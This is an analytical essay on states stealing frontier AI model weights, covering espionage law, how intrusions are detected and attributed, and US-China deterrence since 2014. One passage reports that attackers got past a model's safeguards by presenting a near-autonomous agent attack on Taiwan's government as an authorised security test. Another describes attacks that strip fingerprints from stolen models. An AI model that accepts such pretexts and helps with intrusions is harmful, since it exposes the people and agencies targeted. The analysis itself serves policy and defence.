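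The United States faces this problem most acutely, since it leads in AI and is, by most assessments, the most capable at cyber espionage. Kurosaki argues that its policies already imply that stealing weights is wrongful. The Biden administration created the first export controls on advanced model weights, on national security grounds. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative whose 24 signatories have promised to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". An executive order of June 2026 directed federal agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of AI systems.

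These policies are weaker evidence of a legal shift than Kurosaki suggests. Export controls restrict where American companies may send a model, and imply little about what foreign spies may do. The Trump administration also rescinded the Biden rule in May 2025. A government can spend heavily on protecting something without believing that international law forbids others to steal it, as governments do with their military secrets.

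Austria has gone further than most states. In a 2024 position paper, published after a large cyberattack on its foreign ministry, it extended the stricter view of sovereignty to industrial cyber espionage. Kurosaki asks why, if hacking a chip manufacturer breaches sovereignty, hacking the computers that train an AI model should be different. But Austria has much less to lose from such a rule than the United States, because it does not run espionage on the American scale.

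Washington might reconsider a ban on intrusion if Chinese hackers became as capable as American ones, because the United States would then gain more from the ban and give up less. Kurosaki thinks the rise of AI changes the balance in the same way, because it gives American companies much more worth stealing. The counterargument is that better Chinese models would also give American spies more reason to break into Chinese laboratories. So far, neither the United States nor Britain has adopted the stricter rule. Kurosaki argues that Washington can no longer put off the choice, but does not recommend that it adopt the rule.

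### Spying as accepted practice

Governments have often treated large thefts of secrets as a normal part of international politics. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the records of federal employees, disclosed that hackers had taken background investigation files on more than 21 million people. Such files can help a foreign intelligence service identify American officials and find their weaknesses. US officials suspected that China had directed the operation, which China denied. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the CIA and the NSA, called the theft "honorable espionage work".

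Hayden no longer held office, so the remark was not government policy. But it suggests that an intelligence professional might see such a theft as a success for the other side and a failure of American security. The government that loses the secrets may be angry, but it would be glad to have done the same.

Kurosaki thinks this attitude is harder to justify for weights. The personnel files contained information about the American government's capabilities, whereas a model's weights are themselves a capability. That difference is real, but Kurosaki goes too far in writing that a state which loses the asset loses the capability. The developer loses only its exclusive use of the model and its control over the safeguards.

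President Trump has twice excused Chinese spying by saying that the United States does the same. In June 2025 Fox News host Maria Bartiromo asked him how he could negotiate with China when it had hacked American telecommunications and stolen intellectual property. The Independent's *Trump leaves Maria Bartiromo speechless after suggesting US is hacking China* reports that he replied, "You don't think we do that to them? We do," and added that this was how the world worked.

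The second occasion was in May 2026, after Trump and President Xi discussed cyberattacks and espionage at a meeting in Beijing. Trump told reporters on the flight home, "We spy like hell on them too," according to Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026). A reporter also asked about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside American power and water systems that US officials regard as preparation for sabotage. Trump answered, "Well, you don't know that," then conceded that it was very possible.

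These remarks slightly weaken Buchan's argument that secret spying cannot create customary law because other states have no chance to respond to it. An American president has now openly admitted that his country spies on China. But he described no particular operation and did not claim that the law permitted such spying, and a state can admit to breaking a rule without changing it.

Trump's remarks may have a greater effect on deterrence. A Chinese official who heard him play down espionage in general could reasonably lower *r*, the estimated chance of an American response. But the official would still have to consider that the United States might treat the theft of a frontier model differently, especially since American agencies had publicly condemned Chinese distillation by September 2026.

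Some governments have objected more strongly to espionage. When the Snowden documents revealed American spying on Brazil, President Dilma Rousseff cancelled a visit to Washington and told the UN General Assembly that such intrusion was "a breach of international law". Germany called the American surveillance completely unacceptable. France objected to such behaviour from "partners and allies", which could mean that it expected this from rivals. A government that discovers a theft can thus impose some political cost whether or not international law prohibits the theft, and that cost may be highest between allies.

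Governments are reluctant to use legal language even about destructive attacks. The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures destroyed data and caused tens of millions of dollars of damage. Sander (2019), in *The Sound of Silence*, noted that President Obama blamed North Korea but called the attack "cyber vandalism". That phrase has no clear legal meaning. In 2018 Britain accused Russian military intelligence of a "flagrant violation of international law" but did not specify which rule Russia had broken. A victim of weight theft would have a weaker legal case than either country, so it would probably be at least as vague.

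### Security secrets and commercial secrets

The United States has tried to distinguish stealing secrets to protect a country's security, which it considers acceptable, from stealing them to help the country's companies compete, which it does not. In 2011 the Obama administration said it would help build an international environment that recognised the theft of intellectual property as "unlawful and impermissible". The leaders of the G20 agreed in 2015 that no country should steal trade secrets by cyber means "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The United States and China had made a similar commitment to each other two months earlier.

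Under the G20 wording, a government may spy on a company as long as it does not intend to benefit the company's competitors. The Snowden documents allegedly showed that the NSA had targeted the Brazilian oil company Petrobras. An American official could defend such an operation as a way to learn about energy supplies or corruption, provided the NSA did not pass the information to American oil companies, but Brazil would have had no easy way to check whether it had.

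The distinction between economic espionage and other kinds is political. The Tallinn experts found no such distinction in general international law, and a UN group of government experts left economic espionage out of its 2015 list of norms. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, the prevailing opinion is that no customary ban exists. A state that breaks the G20 promise therefore gives others a reason to criticise it, but the promise alone does not entitle them to take countermeasures.

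The distinction between spying for security and economic espionage is hard to apply to a frontier model, because the same weights can serve an army and a business. If a state's intelligence service steals a model and uses it to find flaws in foreign military software, the theft looks like spying for security. If the service then gives a copy to a national AI company, which uses it to improve its products, the theft also becomes economic espionage. The victim would see the same intrusion in both cases, and might learn of the commercial use only when the company released its next model, if at all.

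A government may steal a model before deciding how to use it. It could want to find out how far ahead a rival was and discover commercial uses for the model months later. Because the G20 promise depends on intent, the government could insist that it had wanted the model only for its security. Investigators would find this hard to disprove, since any state has a plausible security interest in its rivals' most capable AI systems.

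The Strategist's *Economic espionage in the AI age demands new responses* argues that governments should enforce the G20 norm with coordinated diplomatic and economic measures and make clear that it covers AI. Enforcement would be easiest if a stolen model turned up in a commercial product, but would be of little help if the weights stayed inside an intelligence agency.

American policy may also weaken the American case against stealing model weights. American officials describe frontier models as national security assets when they want companies to improve their security. But the United States itself defends the custom that another country's national security secrets are legitimate targets for espionage. Chinese officials could quote those descriptions to argue that stealing a model is honourable work, as Hayden said of stealing the personnel files. An American official who wanted to condemn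 the theft as economic espionage would have to stress that the model was a private company's commercial product, which would make it harder to justify treating the loss as a threat to the nation.

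## How a theft is detected and traced to a state

A government cannot punish a theft that nobody has noticed or that it cannot trace. In the formula for the thief's expected penalty, *d* is the chance that the theft is detected and *a* is the chance that it is traced. Both depend on a chain of work by many people. Someone has to notice the intrusion, link it to a known group of hackers, link the group to individuals and an agency, and judge whether a state directed them. The victim's government then has to decide whether to name that state publicly.

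*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an operation, as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, not a case that investigators either solve or fail to solve, as is commonly thought. Evidence from the victim's computers can often establish how the intruders got in but seldom why they came or who sent them, so conclusions become less certain as the questions become more political. The result also depends on how much effort the victim and its government make, which is usually more when the damage is greater. Copying weights breaks nothing, so a laboratory that saw only an odd login might close the security hole without investigating further. It would certainly investigate if it knew its weights had been stolen.

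### Noticing the intrusion

Most investigations begin with a small technical trace, such as a program that matches known malware, a computer that contacts a server hackers have used before, or an employee's account that suddenly opens remote sessions on other machines. In *M-Trends 2026*, its annual summary of investigations, Google's security firm Mandiant reports that intruders in 2025 had been inside a network for a median of 14 days when the victim learned of them, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher, 2026). For espionage the median was 122 days.

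A typical spy would therefore have time to copy a two-terabyte model five times before being detected, even at one megabyte per second. Free models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about the same length of time. A government that learned of a theft that late would be considering sanctions when anyone could already download a model nearly as good as the stolen one.

These medians do not measure *d*, because Mandiant can count only the intrusions that somebody eventually found, and most of its clients probably watch their data less closely than a frontier laboratory watches its weights. Still, large transfers can go on for a long time. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013), a report on a group of Chinese hackers, describes a victim that lost 6.5 terabytes of compressed data over ten months. At that average pace, two terabytes would take about three months.

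Many skilled intruders avoid detection by hiding in routers and remote-access equipment, which cannot run the usual security software, or by logging in with employees' credentials. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average of 393 days before detection for intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that lets hackers return to a network at will. Companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so a victim that took that long to find an intruder would have lost roughly the first ten months of records. Some hackers also erase logs. The victim may then know that someone was inside without knowing what they took, and may have to assume the worst. A president would have trouble justifying sanctions on that assumption.

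Victims first found the evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%, often to demand a ransom. A state that had copied weights would keep quiet, so a laboratory that missed the theft might learn of it only from an outsider. The industry leaders, officials and researchers whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports as their second most important priority for AI security.

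### Linking the intrusion to a known group

Hackers reuse servers and code to save effort, and many keep office hours. Investigators compare these habits with those seen in earlier cases. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers in 2014, they noted that the hackers' systems checked for instructions during business hours in Shanghai and stopped at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Programmers may also leave traces of their computers' language settings, or name their files in slang. Rid and Buchanan warned that a sophisticated group can fake working hours and language clues fairly easily.

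The hackers who attacked the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018 planted subtler clues. Their malware, Olympic Destroyer, deleted system files and took down the Games' website and public Wi-Fi for several hours. Within days, researchers had found features they associated with groups from China, Russia and North Korea, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a Cyber Law Toolkit entry from CCDCOE, the NATO-linked centre that convened the Tallinn experts. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) suggested that the mixture might be meant to confuse investigators.

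The most convincing clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program, called a Rich header, of the tools used to build it. The part of Olympic Destroyer that wiped files had exactly the same header as an earlier Lazarus program. Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header*, by analysts at the Russian security firm Kaspersky, explains how they spotted the forgery. The header listed an old version of Microsoft's tools, Visual Studio 6, but the program contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces, so someone must have copied the header from the Lazarus program. The analysts also found a second version of the wiper, apparently built in a hurry less than two hours after the attack, in which the hackers had forgotten to replace the genuine header.

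The discovery removed the best evidence against Lazarus, but it did not identify the real culprit. A false trail can also help a thief even if investigators eventually see through it. If that takes them a year, the thief will have had the model to itself during the months when it was most valuable.

### From a group to people and an agency

In 2010 Mandiant thought there was no way to determine how far the Chinese government was involved in the hacking it investigated. Three years later, in *APT1*, it attributed one group's hacking to a unit of the Chinese army. The group had stolen hundreds of terabytes of data from at least 141 organisations since 2006 and kept its access to their networks for an average of 356 days.

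Over two years, Mandiant recorded the hackers logging in to their own attack servers 1,905 times. In more than 97% of these sessions they used internet addresses registered in Shanghai and computers set to simplified Chinese. One hacker had said online that he was in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, and another had registered email accounts with a Shanghai phone number. The Chinese army's Unit 61398 has a 12-storey building in Pudong, and China Telecom had installed special fibre-optic lines for the unit. The unit requires its staff to know English and train in computer network operations.

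None of this showed that a particular hacker was inside the building. Mandiant conceded that a different secret organisation, staffed by Chinese speakers and doing similar work, might be operating just outside the unit's gates, but thought this unlikely. The case against the unit is strong because so many separate facts fit one explanation.

Investigators sometimes link a theft to a state by identifying one of the hackers. In 2014 a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike traced the alias "cpyy" to someone called Chen Ping, whose online photo album showed military hats and an office building. Rid and Buchanan report that the researcher matched the building to the Shanghai headquarters of another army unit. They found that the most convincing public evidence generally came from hackers who had made a mistake or had not considered the traces they left. Careless groups are therefore probably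 overrepresented among the known cases, and the intelligence service most dangerous to a laboratory may be missing from them.

When the FBI investigated QTFY, a group of Chinese contractors, it had powers that a private company lacks. In August 2019 hackers twice tried and failed to break into a NASA server. They used an internet address leased through an account in the name of a man in Changsha, China, according to The Bureau's summary of the FBI's sworn affidavit. In late 2020 and early 2021 the FBI used warrants to obtain records from Google, which led it to five linked accounts. Tracking cookies and shared recovery addresses showed that the same user was opening several of them. Payment records tied the group to its web domains, one of which it had paid for through PayPal with a Chinese debit card.

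*China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, the NSA and CNMF, a US military cyber force, attributes QTFY to a company in Nanjing and lists operations from May 2018 to June 2026. The group's QTRouter system passed traffic through hacked home routers, cameras and other devices, so that an attack directed from China could appear to come from somewhere near the victim. In September 2024, QTFY used previously unknown software flaws against three Energy Department laboratories. The following month, according to the FBI, one of the group's domains pointed to the internet address used in those break-ins. QTRouter disguised the hackers' location, but they still needed servers and domains, which someone had to pay for.

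A top-tier service might avoid leaving even these traces, and its victim would then need evidence from outside its own network. Rid and Buchanan's example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA and other American institutions that came to light in 1998. Military investigators combined evidence from the hacked computers with intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. They concluded with reasonable certainty that the Russian government was responsible. No AI company could gather all this evidence alone, so the chance of tracing a skilled thief depends heavily on whether the company tells its government in time.

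### Holding a state responsible for contractors

Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission drew up in 2001, a state is responsible for what its own organs, such as its army, do in their official role, even if they exceed their orders. It is responsible for the acts of a private group, such as a contractor, only if the group acted on its instructions or under its direction or control.

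The International Court of Justice has interpreted "control" narrowly. In *Nicaragua*, it found that financing, training and equipping the Contra rebels did not make the United States responsible for their abuses. That would have required proof that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. An international criminal tribunal later proposed a looser test, "overall control" of an organised armed group, but in 2007 the court declined to use it to decide when a state is responsible.

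For an army unit such as Unit 61398, identifying the hackers' employer is therefore enough. QTFY is a harder case. The advisory describes business relationships between its parent company and units of China's Ministry of State Security, and says that former soldiers in the group used their contacts to win contracts. US investigators also found payments from the ministry and took them as a sign that the company hacked "on behalf of" China, as quoted in CPO Magazine's *FBI and DOJ Seize PRC-Linked QTFY Hacking Platform*. But the payments could have been for work the ministry had ordered, which would clearly meet the legal test, or for data the hackers had stolen on their own initiative, which would not clearly meet it.

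The FBI's account leaves both possibilities open. Its assistant director, Brett Leatherman, said that the company sells stolen data and hacking services to Chinese military and intelligence agencies, according to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*. The group also had customers outside the Chinese government, and its members traded access to hacked networks with freelancers. In March 2025, the Justice Department made a more direct claim about another Chinese contractor, i-Soon. It alleged that freelancers and i-Soon's employees had hacked at the direction of two Chinese ministries. If proved, that would satisfy the rule.

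A contractor could steal weights first and look for a buyer afterwards. A government that bought them would not become responsible for the break-in unless it acknowledged the act and adopted it as its own, which a secret buyer has strong reason to avoid.

This gap protects the state mainly against countermeasures and legal claims. American officials did not have to prove that China was legally responsible before acting against QTFY in August 2026. The Bureau reports that they seized three of QTFY's domains under a money-laundering law, because the group had sent money from China to the United States to register them. The domains were built into QTRouter and its companion system, QScan, so the seizure disabled both.

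### Private confidence and public proof

Gekker and colleagues argue that the United States can usually identify who was behind an operation, but finds it harder to produce proof the public will believe. The best evidence may come from an intercepted call or an informant, and an agency that publishes it could lose that source. In a 2012 speech, US defence secretary Leon Panetta described a destructive attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later. The press took this as an accusation, but Panetta offered no evidence of a link. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, some experts doubted that North Korea was responsible until the FBI released more of its evidence.

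The delay between private and public attribution was especially long for Olympic Destroyer. Within about two weeks of the attack, anonymous US officials told *The Washington Post* that Russian military spies had carried it out. The US government publicly accused Russia in October 2020, when a grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, as described in the Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. Britain publicly blamed the GRU at the same time.

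| Case | Start of known activity | Public attribution | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 61398 | 2006 | February 2013, by Mandiant | About 7 years |
| Olympic Destroyer | December 2017 | October 2020, by the US and Britain | Nearly 3 years |
| QTFY | May 2018 | August 2026, by the US | Over 8 years |

These intervals include the time taken to find the hackers, build a case and decide to publish it. The FBI has not said when it became confident about QTFY, but it had search results from Google by early 2021. The break-ins at the Energy Department's laboratories came more than three years later. Investigators may have learned a great deal by watching quietly, but the group also had longer to steal.

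Mandiant expected that publishing its evidence would provoke reprisals and that the evidence would lose value once the hackers changed their methods. It published anyway, partly to help other companies defend themselves, and released more than 3,000 technical indicators with the report. Attackers in China nearly overwhelmed its websites the following month. The activity that the report exposed stopped for 41 days and remained below normal until nearly 160 days after publication. The operators of a Spanish-language hacking operation called Careto reacted faster, shutting it down within an hour after Kaspersky exposed it in 2014. Exposure can therefore disrupt a group for months without any government penalty, but it would not recover weights that had already been stolen.

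A government can punish a theft without publicly proving who did it. The US president, for example, can impose sanctions based on secret intelligence or confront another leader privately. But allies may need more convincing before they join in, and so may companies that stand to lose business, so *L* is probably smaller when the government has only private confidence.

China uses the difficulty of attribution to reject accusations. In January 2013 its defence ministry called it "unprofessional and groundless" to accuse the Chinese military of hacking without "conclusive evidence". The ministry was responding to accusations other than Mandiant's, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China?* reported that China again dismissed the charge as groundless when Mandiant published its evidence the next month. Rid and Buchanan advised investigators to express conclusions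 as probabilities, because admitting uncertainty makes an assessment more credible. However, a government that demands conclusive proof can cite that uncertainty as a weakness in the case against it.

Chinese authorities have also begun to make their own attributions. In September 2022 China's national computer virus centre accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. In April 2025 police in Harbin put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list over cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games. Six months later the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the institute that keeps China's official time. Such accusations make it easier for other countries to treat an American charge of weight theft as part of a dispute between two powers that both spy.

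### Insiders, and models used in secret

An employee who copies weights leaves different evidence from a hacker. There may be no malware or foreign server to compare with earlier cases, only a valid account opening files it was permitted to open. If few people have such access, the company may quickly identify the culprit from its logs. Tying that person to a government is harder because the evidence lies in bank transfers, travel and private messages, which the company has no right to search, so the police or a counter-intelligence service would have to take over.

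Investigators can confuse insiders with outside intruders. Mandiant found that intruders who stay for more than a year often use legitimate credentials, so their activity looks like an employee's. The reverse mistake is possible with North Koreans who get remote jobs under false identities. They have real accounts but work for a foreign state, and in 2025 they went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, the same median as for espionage.

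If nobody notices the copying, the victim may have no later chance to detect the theft. Outsiders may eventually see an aircraft built from a stolen design, but an intelligence service can run a stolen model on its own computers, and outsiders would see at most the results. They cannot tell from a newly discovered software flaw, for example, which model found it. The victim's government would need a spy or an intercepted communication to learn that the service had the model.

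Outsiders can detect a stolen model from its behaviour if they can put questions to it. In January 2024, users noticed that an anonymous model posted online gave answers much like those of a Mistral model. Within days, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it. Researchers have since made such comparisons more systematic. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) distinguished 42 versions of language models with over 95% accuracy from their answers to as few as eight questions.

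Similar answers are weak evidence of theft, because a distilled model also learns to imitate the original. A secret marker would be better evidence. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, trained models to give a particular response to a confidential phrase and showed that this behavior could survive further training. A copy of the weights would have this behavior from the start, whereas a distilled model would probably not learn it, because the company doing the distilling would be unlikely to send the phrase by chance.

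A thief can try to hide a stolen model's origin. Nasery and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten recent fingerprinting methods against an attacker who controls the copied model. Their attacks defeated all ten while leaving the model useful. A state service could do the same before giving outsiders access to a stolen model. Comparing the weights themselves would be more conclusive than comparing the model's answers, but investigators could do so only if the thief published or lost control of the file. Even then, a match would show who had the model but not whether they had stolen or bought it.

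### When AI agents do the hacking

In early July 2026 hackers used AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps, to attack government agencies in Taiwan. The Israeli security firm Dream called it the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that up to eight agents worked over four days, mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The hackers got past the model's safeguards by describing the attack as an authorised security test. Dream could not determine which model they had used, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack without naming a culprit.

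Investigators can identify a hacker without knowing which AI model the hacker used, but knowing it would often help. If hackers use a model through an American company's service, the company may have their account details, payments and instructions, much as Google did for QTFY. Lee argues that Chinese developers, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, do not report criminal uses of their models. A state service planning to steal weights would presumably run a downloaded model on its own machines, which would leave no such records with any developer.

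Agents may interfere more with linking an intrusion to a known group. They can work through lunch and at weekends, write in any language and produce new code with little effort, which weakens the clues that come from human habit. Lawfare describes a suspected Chinese espionage group, SilkParasite, that had created seven families of remote-access tools, five of them previously undocumented. If more groups work this way, investigators will find it much harder to recognise the same hackers from one case to the next. They will also have more cases to examine. Lee cites a finding by the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after giving some of the work to DeepSeek and other open models.

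Speed may also help the thief. The agents in Taiwan finished in four days, while the median victim in Mandiant's cases took two weeks to notice an intruder. But limits on outbound data would slow the theft of weights no matter who did the hacking, so agents would save less time stealing weights than they did stealing a few thousand personnel records.

Other evidence would remain. QTFY's scanning was already highly automated, with more than two million tasks on one day in 2024, and the FBI still traced the group through its accounts, payments and domains. Intelligence agencies can also intercept the communications of the people who order an operation and receive what it steals. The loss of technical traces will probably matter most to private companies and to countries without large intelligence services, which depend more on them.

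AI also makes it harder to infer who was behind a break-in from the skill it required. Rid and Buchanan noted that few governments could have built Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, because its makers needed rare technical knowledge and probably centrifuges to test it on. Investigators could therefore narrow the list of suspects before tracing any servers. They can no longer assume that a break-in at a leading AI company required a large organisation, since three researchers broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of a rival's model.

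## What indictments, sanctions and the 2015 US–China agreement achieved

The best evidence that political costs can make a state steal less comes from 2014 to 2016. In sixteen months, the US government charged five Chinese army officers, threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and obtained a public promise from President Xi Jinping. Over roughly the same period, the number of Chinese network break-ins that one security firm detected fell by more than 90%. Analysts still disagree about why the number fell, and by the end of 2018 the US was accusing China of breaking the promise.

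### The pressure on Beijing

President Obama had meant to confront Xi earlier. Mandiant's report on Unit 61398, published in February 2013, gave American officials evidence they could discuss openly, and the two presidents were to meet that June. Then Edward Snowden's leaks turned the world's attention to American hacking. FireEye, the security firm that had since bought Mandiant, concluded in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that the leaks had complicated any leverage Washington had.

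In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of China's Unit 61398 with stealing from American companies, including Westinghouse, US Steel and Alcoa. The United States had never before charged a foreign government's personnel with commercial hacking. China warned that cooperation would suffer, and the officers remained in China. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, doubted that anyone had intended to put them on trial. He told Groll (2015) that the charges had been "tremendously effective" at irritating the Chinese, but also described a good deal of dissatisfaction with American deterrence.

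A second case, which got less attention, began in June 2014, when Canadian authorities arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aerospace trade, at the request of the United States. He had told military hackers in China which files to steal on the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-35 fighter. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) cites later reporting that Chinese officials took his arrest more seriously than the charges against the five officers. Part of that reporting comes from John Carlin, who led the Justice Department's push to charge state hackers and had reason to see it favourably. The claim is still plausible, because investigators could press Su for information while he was in custody but could not reach the officers in Shanghai.

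The economic threat came in April 2015, when Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the American property of anyone involved in serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. According to Groll, officials hoped to strengthen deterrence by sanctioning the companies that received stolen secrets. An army hacker probably has no property in the United States, but a Chinese company that sells abroad may depend on American customers and banks. In late August, newspapers reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. A week before Xi's state visit in September, Obama told business leaders that the measures would show he was more than "mildly upset".

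On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for economic advantage, or "knowingly support" others who did. Obama had won this concession by threatening China with sanctions, and because he never imposed them, the threat cost American companies nothing.

The concession in the 2015 agreement was narrow. Like the G20 promise that followed, it left both countries free to spy for their own security. The word "knowingly" also let either one deny responsibility for a contractor's actions.

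### What FireEye counted

FireEye examined 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. It found that they had broken into organisations' networks 262 times between early 2013 and May 2016. The victims were American in 182 of these cases and from 25 other countries in the other 80.

The monthly figures in the table come from FireEye's data, as reported in FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) and Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016).

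| Period | Active break-ins per month | Events |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | More than 70 | The month before the US charged the five officers |
| Mid-2014 to September 2015 | Falling | Su Bin's arrest, the sanctions order and the threat to use it |
| After September 2015 | About 10, and still falling | The agreement |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | Eight months into the agreement |

The number of active Chinese groups also fell. A FireEye analyst told FCW that the firm had tracked 60 to 70 of them in 2013. Between September 2015 and June 2016, it saw only 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

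The monthly figures count break-ins that were under way, so an intruder who stayed for a year would appear in twelve of them. That is how a single month could have more than 70 when FireEye found only 262 in 40 months. The monthly figures would therefore fall if victims threw intruders out sooner, as companies that had read Mandiant's report may well have done, even if hackers were breaking in as often as before.

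FireEye could also see only what its own investigators, monitoring services and software detected. In mid-2015 it had 3,100 customers in 67 countries (Weedon, 2015, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). The firm thought this gave a reasonable picture of Chinese activity but acknowledged that its view varied by region. Its count would miss hackers who attacked other security companies' customers or who changed their methods so thoroughly that nobody recognised them. FireEye saw no coordinated change in tactics, but some groups had replaced tools that researchers had exposed, and a firm can hardly rule out a change designed to escape its notice.

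FireEye also could not tell what happened to the data afterwards. One group broke into an American technology company and collected files on navigation software, which could help a missile programme or a commercial rival. FireEye's count includes Chinese break-ins of all kinds, so it cannot show whether China kept its promise about commercial theft.

Another security firm's observations suggest that at least part of the fall was real. Kurt Baumgartner of Kaspersky told Reuters (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*, 2016) that a group called Mirage seemed to have stopped attacking American energy companies and turned to Russian government and diplomatic targets. He had also seen new attacks in India, Japan and South Korea by hackers whose tools relied on Chinese characters. FireEye described a similar group that stopped breaking into American organisations after 2014 but continued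 in Taiwan, India and Japan.

### Why the break-ins fell

The fall began more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. FireEye did see a further drop before Xi's visit, and thought China might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment. The May 2014 charges fit the timing much better, since the count began to fall within weeks of them. Groll and Lewis had seen little sign of a change in Chinese behaviour when they spoke in September 2015, but FireEye did not publish its figures until nine months later.

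The timing of the drop also fits Xi's own reforms. He came to power in late 2012 and soon began a campaign against officials and officers who used state resources for private ends, which would have included army hackers who stole secrets for paying companies. In February 2014 he made himself head of a new internet security body. Sanger (2016), in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, wrote that American intelligence officials largely shared FireEye's view that the drop was part of this effort. The biggest change to the army's cyber units, their transfer to a new Strategic Support Force at the end of 2015, came too late to explain the drop, though it may explain why the count stayed low.

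The hackers' later targets should help distinguish the two explanations. Hackers who feared American penalties would leave American companies alone and carry on elsewhere, as Mirage seems to have done. A clean-up of the Chinese army should have reduced break-ins everywhere, and FireEye did report an overall decline across the United States and the 25 other countries. The evidence is mixed, perhaps because both explanations are partly right. In a 2016 article cited in *Attribution by Indictment*, the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith argued that American accusations helped Xi centralise power and fight corruption. If so, the United States was pushing Xi to do something he already wanted, and the same pressure might achieve little against a leader who wanted the stolen information.

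The third possibility is that China moved the work to hackers who were harder to spot. *Attribution by Indictment* also cites a *Washington Post* report of November 2015 that commercial hacking had shifted from the army to a civilian agency after the charges. Later evidence can test this explanation, because if it is right, hackers linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, should have been busy while FireEye's count was at its lowest.

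In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese company, with stealing from Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation firm Trimble between 2011 and May 2017. The indictment did not accuse the Chinese government, but researchers and journalists linked the company to China's Ministry of State Security.

The APT10 case was larger. On 20 December 2018 the Justice Department announced charges against Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. South China Morning Post's *Charges against Chinese nationals* describes them as alleged members of the APT10 hacking group. Hinck and Maurer say that the charges connected them with the ministry and covered hacking from 2006 to 2018. The group had broken into managed service providers, companies that run other firms' computer systems, and through them could reach hundreds of their clients. One such break-in can expose as many secrets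 as dozens of separate ones, so break-ins could fall sharply without an equal fall in theft.

In late 2017 and early 2018, researchers in the United States reported that Chinese hacking for trade secrets had increased again. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative accused China of stepping up economic espionage and used the finding to justify the first tariffs of the trade war. The office was building a case for tariffs, so its findings alone would be weak evidence, but they agree with the researchers' reports. In December the secretaries of state and homeland security used the APT10 charges to accuse China of violating the 2015 agreement, and twelve American allies issued their own condemnations.

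Researchers noticed the increase before the first tariffs, so it is unlikely that China gave up on the agreement because the tariffs had left it with less to lose.

American pressure and Xi's reforms together probably ended a lot of noisy, badly controlled hacking by the army, while the civilian service kept up a smaller number of more careful operations. FireEye described the threat in 2016 as "less voluminous but more focused". This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to protect model weights through similar pressure. A government that cuts its break-ins from 70 to five will presumably keep the five it values most, and stealing a frontier model could well be one of them.

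### Charging hackers who stay at home

Between 2014 and mid-2019, the Justice Department made public at least 24 cases against foreign hackers and online propagandists whom either the department or Hinck and Maurer linked to a state. Seven cases concerned China, seven Iran, six Russia, three Syria and one North Korea. Prosecutors charged 93 people, and police had arrested about six of them (roughly 6%).

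Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, argued a week after the APT10 announcement that the charges had not deterred China. In their view, charging people whom the US could not arrest, for thefts it could not stop, made the country look weak. Williams repeated the criticism when prosecutors charged four Chinese soldiers in February 2020 with hacking the credit agency Equifax. Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* calls the charges "hopelessly anemic" as a response to one of the largest thefts of personal data on record. American officials did not claim that the thefts had stopped, according to WJCT's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don’t They Deter Cyberattacks?*

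Hinck and Maurer largely agreed about deterrence, finding that charges did not seem to hurt governments enough to make them stop, and that the threat of more charges had clearly failed to hold China to its promise. They defended the practice on the grounds that prosecutors also had other aims.

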